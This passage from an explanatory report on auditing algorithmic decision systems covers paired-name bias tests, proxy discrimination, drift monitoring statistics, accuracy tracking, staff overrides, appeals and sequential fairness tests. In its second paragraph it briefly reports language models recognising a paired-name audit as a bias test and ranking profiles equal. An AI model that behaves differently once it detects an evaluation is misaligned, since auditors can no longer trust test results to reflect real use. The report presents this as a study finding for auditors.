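A name may signal social class as well as race, as *AgentFairBench* acknowledges about its own names. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reduces a related problem by choosing names that people had rated as similarly competent and hardworking. Average competence ratings for the racial groups ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. Matching names this way makes race a more likely explanation for any remaining gap, but class could still contribute. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name is harmed whether the cause was race or class, but the auditor can't be as sure that it was race.

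Constructed applications may also be too tidy. When Castleman and colleagues started from anonymised real résumés, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. Models may respond differently when a test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four profiles that were identical except for names signalling different races, and the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference.

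An auditor can make the cases more realistic by changing the names on real past applications, but other details may then contradict the new name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models could still infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details.

The most serious limit is that a system can pass every paired test and still produce unequal outcomes through proxies. For example, the lender's model might ignore names but lower scores in a district where most of group B and few of group A live. Both versions in a pair have the same address, so they get the same score.

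Results on real applicants include the effects of such proxies in their actual proportions. A paired test on names could not have detected the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics, because the company's models never received names. If a system passes the paired test but its real selection rates differ, the auditor should look for proxies, faulty labels and genuine differences in qualifications. Conversely, a name may change scores in the test but leave no gap in the final decisions, perhaps because few real applicants are close to the threshold or because loan officers correct the error.

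## Detecting changes in inputs and accuracy after launch

Drift can make a good test result out of date, so the deployer has to keep measuring after launch. The auditor's main job is to check that the deployer measures the right things, sets sensible limits and responds when a figure goes outside them.

### The monitoring cycle

The invented lender could organise its monitoring in seven steps:

1. Fix a baseline, meaning the normal value of each indicator. The first months of live use are usually a better source than the training data, which may be cleaner than the live inputs. If applications vary with the season, December needs a December baseline.
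2. Log each decision in enough detail to reconstruct it later.
3. Compute the indicators on a fixed schedule. These might include the share of empty fields, the distribution of scores, the approval rate and the share of cases where staff overrule the software.
4. Compare each indicator with limits set in advance.
5. Investigate every alarm. A broken data feed is the cheapest explanation to check, so it should come first.
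6. Act. The lender might repair a field, move a threshold, retrain the model, send more cases to officers or suspend the system.
7. Record the alarm, its cause, the correction and the effect of the correction.

GAO advises agencies to monitor a system more often when a wrong output would do more harm. Systems also need more frequent checks when their inputs change quickly. For example, people who send phishing emails change their tactics to avoid detection, while objects in photographs look much the same from year to year. GAO also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them retire a system and under what conditions they could extend it to new places or uses.

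An auditor can test whether the cycle works by comparing the list of alarms with the list of corrections. If an alarm has no matching entry, staff either ignored it or didn't write down why they took no action. The auditor can also plant a fault, such as dividing every debt by 1,000 in a copy of last month's data, and check whether the monitoring software raises an alarm.

Retraining a model after every drift alarm isn't always wise. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that learn continuously from a stream of data. In 12 of 29 combinations of model and drift detector, runs with more correct alarms also had more prediction errors, and in two combinations they had fewer. This is only a correlation, and unusually difficult data could cause both the alarms and the errors. An auditor still has reason to ask for evidence that past retraining helped.

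### Four kinds of change

Different changes show up in different records:

| What changes | Example at the lender | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | An advertising campaign attracts young people with short credit histories | Inputs and scores, within days |
| How inputs relate to outcomes | In a recession, people with the same income and debts default more often | Repayments, after months |
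| The software | The vendor releases an update, or the credit bureau redefines a field | Scores for stored test cases, immediately |
| How staff use the system | Officers stop reading the files in the middle band | Overrides and time spent on each case |

Specialists call a change in who applies "covariate shift" or "data drift", and a change in how inputs relate to outcomes "concept drift". GAO calls concept drift "model drift", which is confusing because the model itself may not have changed. For medical systems, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists causes such as new equipment, new treatment habits and new diseases.

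The categories can overlap. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing, which adds an enquiry to every file. The inputs have changed, but the people are no riskier. The paper leaves such cases out of its analysis, but an auditor should include them, because some applicants would now be refused for no good reason.

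Software changes are the easiest to isolate. The lender can store a few hundred old applications and score them again every night. If a score changes on a night when nobody planned an update, something in the software has changed. Stable output on live cases is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, as HMRC's unnoticed switch to five years of travel records showed.

Staff can change how they use a system even if the software stays the same. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time, which monitoring the model alone would not have revealed.

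### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure changes in inputs and scores with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of applicants with its share in the baseline:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender's score bands change like this:

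| Score | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 (refuse) | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 (officer decides) | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.90 and above (approve) | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The lender's index of 0.063 would raise no alarm, even though the software now automatically refuses 50% more people than before. The index does not account for where the decision thresholds are, so the lender should also track the approval rate.

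The customary limits for the index should depend on the number of applicants and bands, but they don't. If nothing has changed, random variation alone gives an average index of roughly (number of bands − 1) / (number of new applicants). With ten bands, that is 0.18 for 50 applicants and 0.045 for 200. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, showed the effect by drawing daily batches from the same census data as the baseline, with an alarm limit of 0.2. The index raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more.

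du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to set a limit that suits the sample. The analyst draws thousands of random samples of the right size from the baseline shares and calculates the index for each. The value that only 5% of the samples exceed becomes the limit. For three bands and 10,000 applicants, this limit would be about 0.0006, so chance can't explain the lender's 0.063. Whether the change matters is a separate question. For that, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions, which adds up the smaller share in each band. Here it is 20% + 30% + 40% = 90%.

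An index calculated over all applicants can miss a large change in a small group. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and a fault in the income field changes only their scores:

| Applicants | Below 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.90 and above | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, every group | 20% | 30% | 50% | |
| 9,500 employees, now | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| 500 self-employed, now | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.08 |
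| All 10,000, now | 22% | 30% | 48% | 0.003 |

The index for self-employed applicants is more than four times the threshold for a substantial change, but the overall index is close to zero. The lender therefore needs to calculate a separate index for each important group, with enough applicants in each to keep random variation low.

Changes can also cancel out within one score. If applicants' incomes rise while their debts grow, the average score may stay the same, so the lender should check each input as well. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated a similar problem with a fraud model that blocks suspicious payments. The overall rate of blocked payments and the losses from fraud triggered no alarm, because the drift had increased wrongful blocks in some customer segments and reduced them in others. The share of legitimate payments blocked ranged from 5.3%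 in one segment to 25.4% in another.

### Distribution tests and control charts

A distribution test checks whether chance could explain the difference between new data and the baseline. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adds up the shares in each dataset from the lowest band to the highest and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. In the lender's example, the totals are 20%, 50% and 100% in the baseline and 30%, 60% and 100% in the new data, so the largest gap is 10 percentage points. With 1,000 new applicants, chance would rarely produce a gap above 4 points, so this test would flag the change, which the stability index did not.

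With very large samples, the test flags changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in samples of 100,000. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, while the stability index is only 0.0001. The test also needs categories with a natural order, such as income bands, so it doesn't work well for a field such as the application channel, where "branch", "online" and "phone" could come in any order.

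In Singh's experiment, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test offered the best balance of the five methods. It raised less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, and detected the largest change in applicants' ages on up to 90% of the days. But a single test at the stated 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so the software may have applied a stricter rule than the paper describes. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the fields at once, almost never detected the change in age with its default settings. This suggests that an auditor should test a detector on a known fault before relying on it.

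Distribution tests usually treat each period separately, so a slow trend is easier to see on a control chart, which follows one indicator over time. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a week and the income field is normally empty in 10% of them. The standard error of the weekly percentage is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A chart with limits three standard errors from 10% raises an alarm when the percentage falls below 7.2% or rises above 12.8%.

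If the rate rises to 11% and stays there, this chart will take about eight months on average to raise an alarm, because each week's figure looks unremarkable. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small excesses:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's rate − normal rate − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.5 points, a week at 11% adds 11 − 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 points to the total. At that rate, the total will reach an alarm limit of 4 points after about two months. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends these charts for medical images because methods that compare one time window with another are worse at detecting small, gradual changes.

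Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real drift. In the simulated fraud model, moving the limit from three standard deviations to four roughly doubled the average delay before detection, from 18 batches of data to 35. At five standard deviations, monitoring missed 20% of drifts. The false alarm rate was already below 0.5% at three, so wider limits would have brought little benefit. An auditor can ask the deployer for this kind of calculation, since choosing a limit without estimating the delay is guesswork.

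### Whether alarms signal a loss of accuracy

An alarm about inputs shows that the data have changed, but the change may not affect the model's outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal representation of images in two models that read chest X-rays, in a way that left every output the same. Monitoring the internal representation raised an alarm in all six trials, and monitoring the outputs raised none. When they changed the images themselves, for instance by blurring them, the alarm rates were 97% for the internal representation and 52% for the outputs. Both models performed too poorly to meet the study's quality standard, so these rates may not apply to better models. The result of the six trials doesn't depend on model quality, because the outputs were the same by construction.

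Hospital data also show that inputs can drift with little effect on a model's performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. When COVID-19 arrived, a drift detector raised an alarm after some delay, but the model's average AUC hardly changed. Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images, the detector never detected an increase in the share of men, while with 4,000 it did so once the researchers had added 40% more. Sensitivity also varied by age group. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%.

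*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a harmless change in a deployed system. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. Its monitoring found that the recorded values of one blood test had shifted. The researchers simulated the effect over 18 months and found that the risk estimate moved by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients. The alarm was correct and fixing the field was sensible, although leaving it unfixed would have affected few patients.

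Other changes do more harm, though they don't always worsen the measure that people monitor. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use until 2023. The stability index for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. An alert set at that level would have gone off almost every quarter, so it would not have helped staff decide when to act.

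The model's ranking of patients did not get worse, with an average AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 in the training data. But its calibration did, with the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates rising from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. The forecast of how many beds the hospital would need was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every six months cut the forecast error to 4.0 beds a day, and retraining every three months did no better. The model was meant for bed planning, but a hospital that tracked only AUC would not have detected these errors.

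Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated the use of a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals, with data on 143,049 patients. Their detector for data shifts raised an alarm when one hospital began to order fewer D-dimer tests, which help to detect blood clots. The model's AUC fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and by 0.11 for patients with tumours. The detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. Auditors should therefore track how often staff record a field as well as the values they record. The detector raised an alarm for April 2020 but not for the pandemic period as a whole, so a long comparison period can hide a short disruption.

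The largest study of a deployed system covers a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million patients to predict who will die or go into hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the score's results for 2016, the year of its training data, with those for 2020. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,288 more false positives. Performance did not decline significantly before the pandemic.

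Nineteen inputs had also changed noticeably, including the use of remote appointments. An alarm on those inputs would have coincided with a real loss, but the loss was just as large when the researchers retrained the model without them. The more likely cause is that the share of patients who died or went into hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score still flagged the top 10%, so fewer flags could be correct. If the model had kept its original sensitivity and false positive rate, the lower base rate alone would have reduced precision to about 14.9%. Flagging fewer patients could offset much of that effect, which retraining can do little to change.

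These studies support checking a system's accuracy when an alarm indicates that its inputs have changed. They don't support treating the presence or absence of an alarm as proof of whether the system is causing harm.

### Accuracy when outcomes arrive late or never

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that accuracy tracking is better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring, because accuracy can't be checked until outcomes are known. Banks, for example, usually define default as three missed payments within 12 months, so they must wait a year to see whether a prediction was right.

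A lender can get earlier information by grouping loans by approval date and comparing the groups at the same age. Suppose it approves 1,500 loans each quarter and counts the borrowers who have fallen at least two months behind. In April 2026 its records might show:

| Approved in | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 15 | 36 | 75 |
| April to June 2025 | 16 | 38 | Not yet known |
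| July to September 2025 | 24 | 57 | Not yet known |
| October to December 2025 | 26 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

At three months, chance could explain the rise from 15 to 24. At six months, the rise from 36 to 57 has a z-score of 2.2, which makes it harder to attribute to chance. The lender has good evidence of a problem six months before the 12-month results arrive. The lender should also compare each group's results with the model's predictions, because it may have deliberately accepted riskier applicants.

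A single default rate for all current loans would be misleading here. If the lender doubled its lending, the rate would fall at first, but only because the new loans hadn't had time to default.

A benefits agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates it, so selective labels affect monitoring as well as training. The agency can have experts review a random sample of claims every month, including claims that the system didn't flag. If the experts normally find errors in 10% of decisions, a sample of 200 measures the rate to within about 4 percentage points. A sample that size would reveal a doubling of the error rate, but probably not a rise from 10% to 12%.

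The sample reviewed for errors has to reflect the current population. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that reviews 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. The reviewers find 7 errors among the men and 2 among the women, an overall error rate of 9%. If women later make up 90% of patients and the hospital keeps the same sample, reviewers will still find a 9% error rate, while the true rate will be about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't follow from its own counts.) An input alarm can help reviewers notice such a shift and change their sample.

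A quicker method uses the model's probabilities. Suppose the lender approves 600 people with a score of 0.95 and 400 with a score of 0.90. If the scores are well calibrated, 570 + 360 = 930 of the 1,000 should repay, so the lender can estimate a repayment rate of 93% on the day it approves the loans. If next month's applicants have lower scores, the estimate will fall.

The estimate depends on the assumption that people with the same inputs still repay at the same rate. In a recession, repayment might fall by ten percentage points among people with unchanged incomes and debts. The model would give them the same scores as before, so the estimate would stay at 93% while the true rate fell to 83%. This assumption can fail in practice, as it did for the Perth model, whose calibration worsened while its ranking held up.

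Researchers have tried to make such estimates more robust. *FMMO* (2026) combines an accuracy estimate based on the model's confidence with a drift detector and a check for changes in the reasons for its predictions. It raises an alert if any of the three shows a change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models and aims to ignore harmless changes. But no method that uses only inputs and scores can detect a change that appears only in outcomes. The lender should compare its earlier estimates with repayments as they come in, and stop relying on the estimates if the two diverge.

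### Staff overrides

The rate at which staff overrule a system may rise because the model has got worse or because new staff trust it less, and may fall because the model has improved or because overworked staff have stopped checking. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that judges will follow a risk score more often if they see it in more cases, and less often if it labels many people as high risk or they don't trust it. An auditor should therefore break down overrides by officer, reason, score and workload before drawing conclusions about the model.

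*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time.

A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the tool influenced the judges, since they might have made many of the same decisions without it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a randomised trial of the same tool which found that giving it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions. To measure influence, an auditor needs to know how often staff would agree with the software without seeing its output. Officers could record their own decision before seeing the output in a random sample of cases.

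Outcomes can help show whether overrides are justified. The review also describes research on 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were much less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or had aggravating circumstances. This suggests, though only tentatively with so few judges, that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In other settings, people often overrule good advice. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, cites four earlier studies in which overrides tended to make decisions worse.

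An auditor could run a similar check on a lender whose software only makes recommendations. Suppose officers approved 300 applicants whom the software recommended refusing. Their average score was 0.80, so about 240 should have repaid, but 255 did. That difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, which suggests that the officers knew something useful. The auditor can't run the same check on people whom officers refused against the software's advice, because there is no record of whether they would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

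In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that audits of fraud detection should examine how investigators use risk scores as well as whether the scores are accurate. Investigators may rely too heavily on a score or favour fraud patterns they already know. He treats this as a predictable result of working under pressure, which makes the people who design the process responsible.

### Appeals and complaints

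Appeals and complaints can reveal errors that affect too few people to noticeably change an overall indicator. For example, several complaints might come from families who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by land. The deployer should therefore categorize each complaint by cause and link it to the decision log.

The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong, because people differ in how likely they are to appeal. Suppose the lender's refused applicants respond like this:

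| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3,200 | 980 |
| Appealed | 320 (10%) | 30 (3%) |
| Won the appeal | 96 (30% of appeals) | 15 (50% of appeals) |
| Successful appeals per 100 refusals | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Group B seems to suffer half as many errors per refusal as group A, but its members appeal much less often and win more often when they do. Perhaps only those with the strongest cases appeal, or perhaps the lender makes more mistakes about group B. To find out, the auditor can have someone review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, in the same way as the appeals. The auditor should also read the refusal letters, since people can't challenge a decision if the letter doesn't say how or doesn't mention that software was involved.

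Surveys have a similar problem. One participant in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. According to research cited in NIST's report on the workshops, people also may not report a problem if reporting it is too much trouble or they don't know they can. The people who don't report problems may include those a system harms most.

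### What practitioners find difficult

That report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots and AI agents, though it says the concepts also apply to other kinds of machine learning. It collects what practitioners said but doesn't measure how common each problem is.

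Many of the obstacles occur early in the monitoring cycle. Participants weren't sure how to choose a baseline or how far an indicator should move before someone acts. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". There are few trusted standards, and measures designed for one use may not suit another. Some organisations also have no plan for responding to alarms.

The data is also hard to get. Outcome data is often late, expensive or unavailable, and logs may be scattered across systems that belong to different companies. Privacy commitments can prevent a vendor and a deployer from sharing their data. Rao and colleagues also report a shortage of qualified staff, high costs, and commercial pressure to release products quickly. Customers may be unwilling to pay for monitoring, and companies have little incentive to report incidents.

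Some of these problems are less serious for a credit model than for a chatbot. The lender's model produces one number per applicant, and repayment is a fairly clear outcome, so staff don't need to judge thousands of free-form answers. Late outcomes, scattered logs and arbitrary limits affect both systems. A deployer that buys its model also depends on the vendor to announce updates, so the nightly test on stored applications is especially useful.

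Participants also asked how far anyone can trust a company's monitoring of its own compliance, and how monitoring differs from an audit. The conditions for an audit suggest that a deployer's monitoring isn't an audit by itself, because the deployer isn't independent. Its monitoring can still supply much of the evidence for an audit if an outside auditor can recalculate the indicators from the original logs and see the alarms that staff decided to ignore.

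## Tracking fairness over time

A gap between groups can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a large employer closes in a district where many members of group B live, and some of the invented lender's applicants lose their jobs. The lender keeps its model and thresholds, but the approval rate for product X falls from 30% to 24% in group B and from 40% to 39% in group A, so the impact ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.62.

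Researchers call this fairness drift. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) defined it in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* as "differential performance drift across subpopulations", meaning a model's accuracy changes more for one group than for another. The term now often covers any change in a disparity after launch. At the lender, the scores may still be accurate, because people who have lost their jobs are less likely to repay. The wider gap is a reason for the auditor to investigate, but it doesn't prove the model has become worse.

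### Property assessment in Cook County

In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) followed one system through three deployments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assesses the value of each home, and the owner's property tax is proportional to that value. Liu considers the tax fair if the county assesses every home at the same share of its market price. For years it assessed cheaper homes at a higher share, so their owners paid too much.

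Until 2018, the county used a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted the results by hand without documenting why. The new system uses much more detailed location data and a machine-learning model built from many decision trees. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year and keeps the values for three years, so the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

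Liu measured the disparity as a slope:

slope = change in ln(assessed value / sale price) for each increase of 1 in ln(sale price)

A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same share of their price on average. Chicago's slope was −0.43 in 2020, so if the county assessed a $200,000 home at its full price, it would assess a $400,000 home at 74% of its price.

To separate the reform from other events, Liu compared Chicago with the suburbs that had not yet received the new system:

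effect = (change in Chicago's slope) − (change in the suburbs' slope over the same period)

The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole county equally. It gives the effect of the reform only if the slopes would have moved in parallel without it. Before 2021, there was no clear sign that they were diverging.

The Chicago comparison used 176,567 home sales. The reform raised the slope by 0.216, which removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. In the example above, the county would now assess the $400,000 home at 86% of its price. The improvement appeared in the first quarter, lasted for the two years studied and survived owners' appeals. The suburbs had no such gain:

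| Area | First values from the new system | Effect on the slope | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2021 | +0.22 | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Northern suburbs | 2022 | +0.04, not significant | 17.1% | 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs | 2023 | +0.01, not significant | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The northern suburbs needed little correction because their old values were already fairly accurate and only half as unequal as Chicago's. The southern suburbs are harder to explain, because their slope in 2017 was −0.46, about as bad as Chicago's.

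### How the housing market changed the result

Liu's explanation starts with the years when the southern suburbs' assessed values were frozen. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. An invented pair of homes shows the effect:

| | Cheaper home | More expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed value, frozen | $120,000 | $360,000 |
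| Price at first | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Assessment share at first | 120% | 90% |
| Price later | $180,000 | $500,000 |
| Assessment share later | 67% | 72% |

The cheaper home's disadvantage has disappeared, even though neither assessment changed. In the southern suburbs, the part of the slope that reflects differences between neighbourhoods rose from −0.23 in 2017 to −0.05 in 2020 and +0.05 by 2022. Most of that change came from the market, so the new system had little of this disparity left to remove.

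Resale prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but by only 4% in 2023. The new model valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, so it overvalued the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest, which were mostly cheap ones. In Chicago, similar neighbourhoods kept getting more expensive after the reassessment, and the same model undervalued them, which happened to favour their owners.

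The first part of this explanation has stronger support, because anyone can compare frozen values with later sale prices, while the second rests on a correlation across neighbourhoods. Liu also rebuilt simplified models to test why accuracy didn't improve in the south, but these were not the county's own.

The estimates are also less certain than you would expect from the number of sales, because the county switched whole areas at once and there were only three areas. With a method that takes this into account, the Chicago effect has a p-value of 0.03 in the main analysis and 0.08 in a version that doesn't adjust for neighbourhoods' racial composition. The difference between the effects in Chicago and the southern suburbs has a p-value of 0.11. Treating the townships as independent makes both results highly significant but probably overstates the evidence.

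The reform also made several changes at once. In 2021 the county applied an extra adjustment to make assessments less unequal, then dropped it in later years. Chicago's 2024 reassessment kept about 70% of the improvement without the adjustment, so it can't account for most of the gain.

An auditor would have praised the model after studying only Chicago, but might have called it useless after studying only the southern suburbs. To isolate the effect of a reassessment, the auditor can compare the old and new assessed values against the same sales, so that any difference comes from the reassessment. Changes between reassessments come from prices and the mix of homes sold.

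### Fairness drift in surgical risk models

Medical data show that updating a model doesn't reliably restore fairness. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. Liu credits this paper with introducing the term "fairness drift", though two of the team had used it in 2022.

The researchers trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission or pneumonia within 30 days. They measured each model's performance by race and sex every quarter until 2023. They also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated when a drift detector showed that its probabilities had become less accurate. The detector assessed all patients together, as is common in practice.

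The pneumonia model became less accurate for both groups, but more so for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration helped both groups but left the new gap in place. For the readmission model, updates reduced a growing accuracy gap between women and men to nearly its original size.

The results for sex also depended on the measure. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the calibration gap narrowed. Over the same years, the accuracy gap between women and men grew. Recalibration improved the probabilities mostly for men, which made the calibration gap larger than it was without updates. An auditor should therefore track each group's own figures as well as the gap, because a gap can shrink when predictions get worse for the better-served group.

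The study is exploratory. It tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although it used a stricter significance level of 1%. Women accounted for only 9% of the operations, so their quarterly results were noisy.

### Why monthly tests give false alarms

Suppose a lender treats two groups identically and tests for a gap every month at the 5% level. If the monthly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

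1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Monthly data are also too sparse to show much. Product X receives about 83 applications a month from group B. With an approval rate of 30%, the standard error of that rate is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 83), or about 5 percentage points. Group A's rate varies too, which brings the standard error of the gap to about 6 points. The true gap is 10 points, but in most months the measured gap falls between −2 and 22 points. A monthly test would detect the gap only about one month in three.

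Combining each month's data with the previous months' gives a more precise estimate. But if the lender runs an ordinary test on the growing total every month, the chance of a false alarm within a year is still about 20%. If the lender keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is practically certain. An ordinary test keeps its 5% false alarm rate only if the auditor runs it once, at a time chosen in advance.

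### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that allows the auditor to look after every decision. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the lender favours group A. In each round, the auditor draws one applicant at random from each group and counts an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The gambler's wealth then changes as follows:

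new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (A's result − B's result))

The gambler must choose the stake before seeing the two results. With a wealth of $1.20 and a stake of 0.2, the next round has three possible endings:

| Decisions | Calculation | New wealth |
|---|---|---|
| A approved, B refused | 1.20 × (1 + 0.2) | $1.44 |
| Both approved or both refused | 1.20 × 1 | $1.20 |
| A refused, B approved | 1.20 × (1 − 0.2) | $0.96 |

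If the groups have equal approval rates, the first and third endings are equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then shows that the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The auditor reports a gap if the wealth reaches $20, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system.

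If the stake is well chosen from the start, the wealth for product X, where the approval rates are 40% and 30%, would grow by about 1.1% a round. It would reach $20 after roughly 275 pairs, or a little over three months of group B's applications. In practice, software adjusts the stake as results come in, so detection takes longer. Detection time is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a 5-point gap would take more than a year to detect.

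An auditor who allows a small gap can subtract the tolerance from each difference and run one bet for each direction. Raising the alarm limit to $40 keeps the 5% error rate across the two bets together. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test would need about 1,300 pairs, or 16 months of data, to detect the lender's 10-point gap.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Without correction, the ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms. A corrected version, which halved the significance level after each test, usually took longer than the betting method to detect a real gap.

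### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a range for the gap as well as an alarm. The auditor bets against every possible value of the gap and discards those that the bets refute. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which applies the idea to checking labels, uses two gamblers for each value, one betting that the true value is higher and the other that it is lower. The auditor discards a value once either gambler reaches $40. With 95% probability, the remaining range contains the true value at every look.

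The table shows the disadvantage of this if product X's measured gap were exactly 10 points every month. The confidence sequence is approximate and tuned to be most precise after a year.

| Months of data | Ordinary 95% interval for the gap | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 22 points | −15 to 35 points |
| 2 | 1 to 19 | −5 to 25 |
| 4 | 4 to 16 | Just above 0 to 20 |
| 12 | 6 to 14 | 4 to 16 |

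The ordinary interval excludes zero after two months, and the confidence sequence excludes it after four. The confidence sequence takes longer because it allows for checking the results at any time.

The guarantees hold only if the auditor knows each applicant's group and either draws applicants at random or knows the chance of selecting each one and weights the results to match. A simple confidence sequence also assumes that the true gap is constant. The betting test can handle drift because it checks whether the gap has been zero throughout. It will eventually detect a gap that opens and persists, but may miss one that closes again. An auditor who tests ten products must also divide the 5% among them.

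### What near-threshold cases cost

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many queries a related method needs. They audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, allowed a gap of 5 points between men and women, and stopped each audit after at most 4,000 queries. Each model below exceeds the tolerance:

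| Data and measure | True gap | Average queries | Audits with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dataset, share predicted to be high earners | 17.2 points | 191 | 0% |
| Californian census data, share predicted to be high earners | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 25% |
| Adult dataset, share of real high earners identified | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 80% |

In these three scenarios, the method never cleared a model that should have failed, but it often reached no verdict when the gap was close to the tolerance. A single test on all the available cases, up to 4,000, was right in every run of the same scenarios. The stopping limits also lack the exact guarantee of the betting test. If an auditor already has thousands of decisions and needs only one answer, an ordinary test planned in advance is the better choice.

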